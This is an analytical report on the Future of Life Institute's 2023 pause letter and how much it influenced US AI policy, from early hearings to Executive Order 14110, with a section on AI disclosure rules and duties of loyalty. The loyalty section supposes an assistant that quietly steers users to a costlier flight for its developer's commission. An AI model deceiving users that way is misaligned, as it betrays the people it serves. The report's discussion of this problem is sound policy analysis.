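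Such laws are cheap to obey and help against fraud. They do less about the harms in the recent lawsuits, because a teenager can know that a companion is software and still become dependent on it. Character.AI already displayed a notice that its characters' words were made up when Megan Garcia's son was using it.

### Whose side the adviser is on

A user may know that an adviser is a machine but not whose interests it serves. The Future of Life Institute gave as examples a system that quietly favours one airline when booking flights and one that favours diagnoses leading to more profitable drugs. At a minimum, it wanted developers to disclose such conflicts of interest alongside the affected answer. Ideally, it wanted the law to impose a duty of loyalty, which would require putting the user's interests first, as a lawyer must with a client. A human adviser who relied on an AI would be responsible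 if the AI breached that duty.

The problem became more pressing in early 2026, when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers and says they do not influence them. That satisfies the usual rule for sponsored content, but FLI was worried about bias in the answers themselves. Suppose an assistant recommends a $320 flight over an equally good one at $300 because its developer earns a commission on it. The customer sees a sensible suggestion and has no reason to look for the cheaper flight. An auditor could detect the bias by requesting thousands of flight recommendations and comparing them with the available prices, but no federal law requires anyone to run that test.

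Schatz has proposed a duty of loyalty for online companies since 2018, in his Data Care Act, but that duty concerns how they handle customers' personal data. Neither version of his Labeling Act contains such a duty for AI advice. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that lied about its commissions, but it would have a harder case against one that said nothing about them. FLI's proposal would have settled the harder case.

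## How much the letter changed Washington's agenda

Before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was already claiming credit for the attention AI was getting. On 21 September 2023, it wrote that its letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and listed congressional hearings and emergency White House meetings among the events that followed. In a newsletter from about the same time, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, FLI limited the claim to the conversation about existential risks.

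FLI's claims became more modest over time. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) credited it in *The Pause Letter* with starting a debate about whether to halt giant AI experiments. He welcomed Biden's order but did not say that the letter had led to it. FLI's newsletter that month, *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024), described the letter as "helping propel forward discussions around AI risks".

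Two prominent signatories judged the first six months after the letter differently. Stuart Russell had once compared humanity to someone who answers an emailed warning of an alien landing with an out-of-office message. He said that after the letter, governments came back to the office and read the email. Gary Marcus saw a lot of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws. Both could be right if the letter affected discussion in Washington more than action.

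### From the letter to the executive order

The letter is dated 22 March, but most of the press reported it on 29 March, so any effect on Washington should be counted from the later date.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Under way before the letter? | Known connection with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Senator Mike Rounds rejects a pause | No | Direct response |
| 30 March | Reporters ask the White House about the letter | The White House points to its 2022 Blueprint | Direct response |
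| 30 March | A nonprofit asks the Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT-4 | Probably | The nonprofit's president had signed the letter |
| 4 April | Biden discusses AI with his science advisers | Unclear | None in his public remarks |
| 11 April | NTIA asks for comments on AI audits | Probably | None |
| 13 April | Senator Chuck Schumer announces a framework for AI legislation | Probably | None |
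| 19 April | A Senate armed services subcommittee holds a hearing on military AI | The subcommittee's interest dates from at least 2018 | Rounds cites the letter and opposes a pause |
| 4 May | Vice President Harris meets the heads of four AI companies | Unclear | None |
| 16 May | Sam Altman testifies in the Senate | Some senators already wanted a digital regulator | Another witness had signed the letter |
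| 30 May | Company leaders sign a statement on extinction | Altman had spoken of the danger in January | Some people signed both |
| 20 June | Members of the House introduce the National AI Commission Act | Yes, since January | None |
| 21 July | Seven companies make commitments at the White House | Unclear | None |
| 24 October | Max Tegmark submits a statement to Schumer's forum | No | Tegmark describes the letter |
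| 30 October | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | In part | None |

Congress had also begun to look at AI before the letter. On 8 March, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing on the technology's risks and opportunities (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Schumer announced his framework only 15 days after the first press reports of the letter, and said then that he had already circulated it among experts.

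The timing of an office's actions is weak evidence of the letter's influence. An office that acted within days had probably started work before the letter came out, and many other things could have prompted one that acted months later. Officials' statements about why they acted are better evidence, but there are few of them.

### What officials said about the letter

The White House noticed the letter at once. On 30 March a reporter asked the press secretary whether the administration would regulate AI as the signatories wanted. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she answered that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, already directly addressed a number of the challenges FLI had raised. She referred at least five times to a "comprehensive process" for coordinating the government's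 approach, but had nothing to announce. People in the room laughed when the reporter read out Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die.

The press secretary's answer suggests that the administration saw the letter as a reason to talk about work it had already begun. But she would have been unlikely to admit that outsiders were setting the president's agenda, so her answer doesn't rule out some influence.

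Five days later Biden met his council of science advisers to discuss AI. In his public remarks, Biden (2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*) also referred to the Blueprint and said that companies should make sure their products were safe before releasing them. He did not mention the letter. Asked whether AI was dangerous, he said, "It remains to be seen. It could be." VentureBeat's *Biden says U.S. must address potential risks of AI* noted that the meeting came nearly a week after the letter, which connects the two only in time. In June, Biden (2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*) reviewed what his administration had done that year, starting with this meeting and then turning to the company heads' visit in May.

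When the order came out, Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, gave the Associated Press one account of the president's motives. Reed said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog and had learned about voice cloning. He said Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI while at Camp David, which added to his worries. An aide's anecdote does not fully explain a long order that many offices helped to write, but the experiences Reed described have little to do with FLI.

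The clearest early response in Congress was hostile. On 29 March, Rounds, the senior Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, warned that a pause could raise "national security" concerns, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*. But he also said that day that AI should meet the ethics and privacy standards that apply to other activities. Fox News' *Elon Musk’s call to pause AI developments ‘exactly correct’* found members of both parties calling for oversight while the White House said little.

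Rounds returned to the letter on 19 April at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, recorded in *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023). He told the three witnesses that the greater risk was to stop while America's rivals leapt ahead, and all three agreed. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, thought a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible". Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days", apart from the advantage the United States had given up. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the security company Shift5, expected rivals to carry on regardless. Matheny did offer one argument for a pause, that American laboratories needed to improve their security before somebody stole their models.

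The pause was thus discussed at a hearing, the first step of uptake, but mainly as an idea for a senator to reject. The subcommittee's chairman, Joe Manchin, was more interested in rules. Before Rounds questioned the witnesses about the letter, Manchin had asked them to send ideas for legislation within 30 to 60 days. Fox News concluded that week that Washington had "largely ignored" the idea of a pause.

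European politicians responded more warmly. On 17 April, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published their own letter. They shared some of FLI's concerns but found some of its statements alarmist, and they asked Biden and the president of the European Commission to convene a summit. No comparable group in Congress responded this way.

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

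On 30 March the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a small research nonprofit in Washington, filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023). CAIDP argued that the FTC had said AI should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound", and that GPT-4 was none of these. It asked the commission to investigate OpenAI, block further commercial releases of GPT-4 and ensure safeguards were in place. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint*, reported that civil society groups had coordinated the complaint with a call for European regulators to act.

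CAIDP's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed FLI's letter, as NBC Boston's *OpenAI Faces Complaint to FTC* noted. Unlike the letter, CAIDP's complaint named one company, relied on an existing ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and went to an agency that could enforce that ban. It focused on commercial releases, so OpenAI could have kept training stronger models. Lawyers seldom write such a complaint in a day, so CAIDP had probably started writing it before the press reported the letter.

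In July, The Washington Post reported that the FTC had opened an investigation of OpenAI. The commission asked about false statements that ChatGPT had made about real people and about the company's handling of personal data, but it did not order OpenAI to stop releasing models. The investigation went further toward what CAIDP wanted than any government action went toward FLI's pause, although the FTC didn't say whether CAIDP's complaint had prompted it.

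### How FLI pressed its case

FLI relied heavily on the media. Around the letter's six-month anniversary, its leaders gave interviews to Semafor, The Guardian, Wired and other outlets, and Anthony Aguirre published an op-ed in The Hill, a newspaper widely read in Congress. In a video, FLI asked American lawmakers to regulate AI. It also drew up a list of safety questions and encouraged policymakers and journalists to put them to AI companies.

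The institute's most direct access to the Senate came through Schumer, who had invited Tegmark to one of his closed AI Insight Forums. Tegmark's written statement, *AI Insight Forum* (2023), submitted on 24 October, called for licences, a federal AI authority and compulsory cybersecurity standards for developers of advanced AI. It proposed registering hardware and training runs to help enforce those standards. Tegmark also wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be liable for harm and the law to state clearly that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated text, even if someone else supplied the prompt. Finally, he asked for more federal money for safety research, risk measurement and countermeasures against misuse.

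Because the subject of that day's forum was innovation, Tegmark argued that Americans could get nearly all the benefits they expected from AI by refining existing models, without building systems beyond human control. In response to the argument about China, he wrote that even if the United States won the race to build uncontrollable AI, it could lose its security and social stability in the process. He did not ask for another six-month pause, and he left out watermarking.

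Biden signed his order six days after Tegmark's statement. Tegmark was writing to senators, and officials must have largely finished such a long order by then, so his statement can hardly have affected it.

Other forms of pressure are harder to trace. Anyone may answer an agency's request for comments, so one submission among the many NTIA received would be weak evidence of influence. Federal lobbying reports list how much an organisation spent and which bills it discussed, but not what its lobbyists said or whether they persuaded anyone. The law also limits how much a charity such as FLI can lobby. Under the test many charities choose, a charity can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, whereas Meta spent about $19 million in 2023.

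In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, which had also given grants to FLI, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that these fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. Some also suspected that licensing would help the leading AI companies, to which the funders had ties. Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows which policies to support.

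The critics' concern is reasonable because a staff member who drafts a senator's questions can influence policy more than a petition can. But the same reporting weakens the claim that the letter was decisive, because if people worried about AI risk were already working inside government, some of what happened after March would have happened without FLI.

### ChatGPT and regret over social media

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users by the end of January 2023, two months after its release. The chatbot probably explains both the letter and much of Washington's interest in AI. Manchin said in April that the commission on military AI and the "seeming overnight success" of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E had reinforced his subcommittee's belief in AI's importance.

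Several senators had tried ChatGPT themselves, and at the hearing on 16 May two of them raised worries that had not come from FLI. In the transcript published by Hendrix, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee described asking it for a song that sounded like Garth Brooks, and wanted to know who would pay the songwriters. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had asked it to write a tweet about long lines at a polling place, and it invented another address for voters to go to.

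Officials also repeatedly brought up social media. Senator Dick Durbin said that Congress had given online platforms room to grow through Section 230 and that he wasn't sure he was happy with the outcome. Manchin opened his questions with the same law. Biden told his science advisers that social media had already shown the harm powerful technology could do without safeguards. Peter Welch, who had proposed a commission for digital platforms the year before, now wanted an agency to deal with AI too. ChatGPT's popularity alone does not explain why lawmakers were ready to consider rules so early, and this regret about social media helps explain it.

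### The companies and the extinction statement

The companies' requests for regulation probably had at least as much effect as the letter. The evening before the May hearing, Altman dined with dozens of lawmakers, several of whom told CNBC that his comments had impressed them (PBS NewsHour, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*). Less than two weeks earlier, Harris had met him and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Anthropic while the administration announced its own AI initiatives (Boak, 2023, *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks*). IBM's Christina Montgomery told the senators that her company had been asking for targeted regulation for years.

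The letter may have pushed some companies to speak up, since they would rather help write the rules than face a moratorium, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Altman had other reasons to visit Washington, including that senators had already heard of his company's product.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, issued the second public warning of the spring. Its single 22-word sentence called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, along with more than 350 other executives, researchers and engineers. None of the three had signed FLI's letter.

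The statement was easier to sign than the letter because it asked nobody to do anything, so a company head could endorse it and keep training larger models. But it made the danger harder to dismiss as the worry of outsiders or of Altman's competitors. The April and May hearings came before the statement and so can't be attributed to it, but it may well have affected the discussions that followed.

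The letter contributed to the statement at most by making it easier to say in public what some leading people in AI already believed. Bengio and Russell signed both, but Altman had said in January 2023, before the letter, that the bad outcome would be "lights out for all of us". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, hadn't signed the letter, and he left Google at the start of May so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

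### Public opinion

Polls soon found support for a pause. On 3 April the polling company YouGov told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter about AI's "profound risks", and asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine percent supported it and 13% opposed it. The question mentioned experts who wanted a pause but none who opposed it, which probably increased support.

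Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in the effective altruism movement, asked 2,444 American adults a somewhat more neutral question that spring. It estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause and 25% would oppose one, while 70% would support an AI regulator like the Food and Drug Administration and 21% would oppose it. The senators who discussed the two ideas in May were also more united behind an agency than behind a pause.

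These surveys measured agreement, which takes little commitment to express to a pollster. Rethink Priorities also found that most people worried little about AI in their daily lives, so a senator who ignored the proposed pause had little to fear from voters. The polls also cannot be used to measure how many minds FLI changed, because neither organisation had asked the same question before the letter.

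The Pew Research Center asked one question before and after the letter. In December 2022, 38% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In a survey of 11,201 adults the following summer, 52% were. The letter came between the two surveys, but so did ChatGPT's spread, the release of GPT-4, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement.

### Decisions, measures and respectability

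There is very little evidence that the letter changed government *decisions*. The White House announced nothing in response, Congress didn't take up the moratorium, and no official seems to have cited the letter as the reason for a particular action. NTIA's inquiry and Ted Lieu's commission bill would very probably have gone ahead without it. FLI may have brought some meetings forward or made a few officials more willing to hold them. Such effects would leave little trace, so it would be wrong to claim confidently that the letter had no effect at all.

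The evidence that FLI supplied *measures* is somewhat stronger, since its proposals on compute and audits resemble parts of Biden's order. But other people were making the same proposals, and Matheny's were much closer to the eventual text. On 19 April Matheny recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models above a certain size. Biden's order did almost exactly that, under the same law. Matheny also wanted government contracts to require cloud providers to check their customers' identities.

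Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft the order, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND confirmed its involvement and said its job included sharing research with policymakers. People concerned about severe AI risks therefore appear to have shaped the reporting rules, but the best-documented influence came from RAND, whose head had told the Senate that a pause was impracticable. FLI and RAND may have resembled each other because both drew on the same small group of researchers.

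The evidence best supports the view that the letter made concern about catastrophic AI risk more respectable, which Tegmark said in September was his main aim. It gave reporters a reason to ask the White House about that risk and gave senators a proposal they had to answer. In July two signatories, Bengio and Russell, testified before the Senate subcommittee that had heard Marcus in May. FLI can claim only part of the change, because both were eminent enough to be invited anyway, and the extinction statement and Hinton's warnings also helped. But in March reporters had laughed at a prediction of human extinction, and seven months later Tegmark could raise the same danger in writing with Schumer, the Senate majority leader, who ran the forum with Mike Rounds and other senators.
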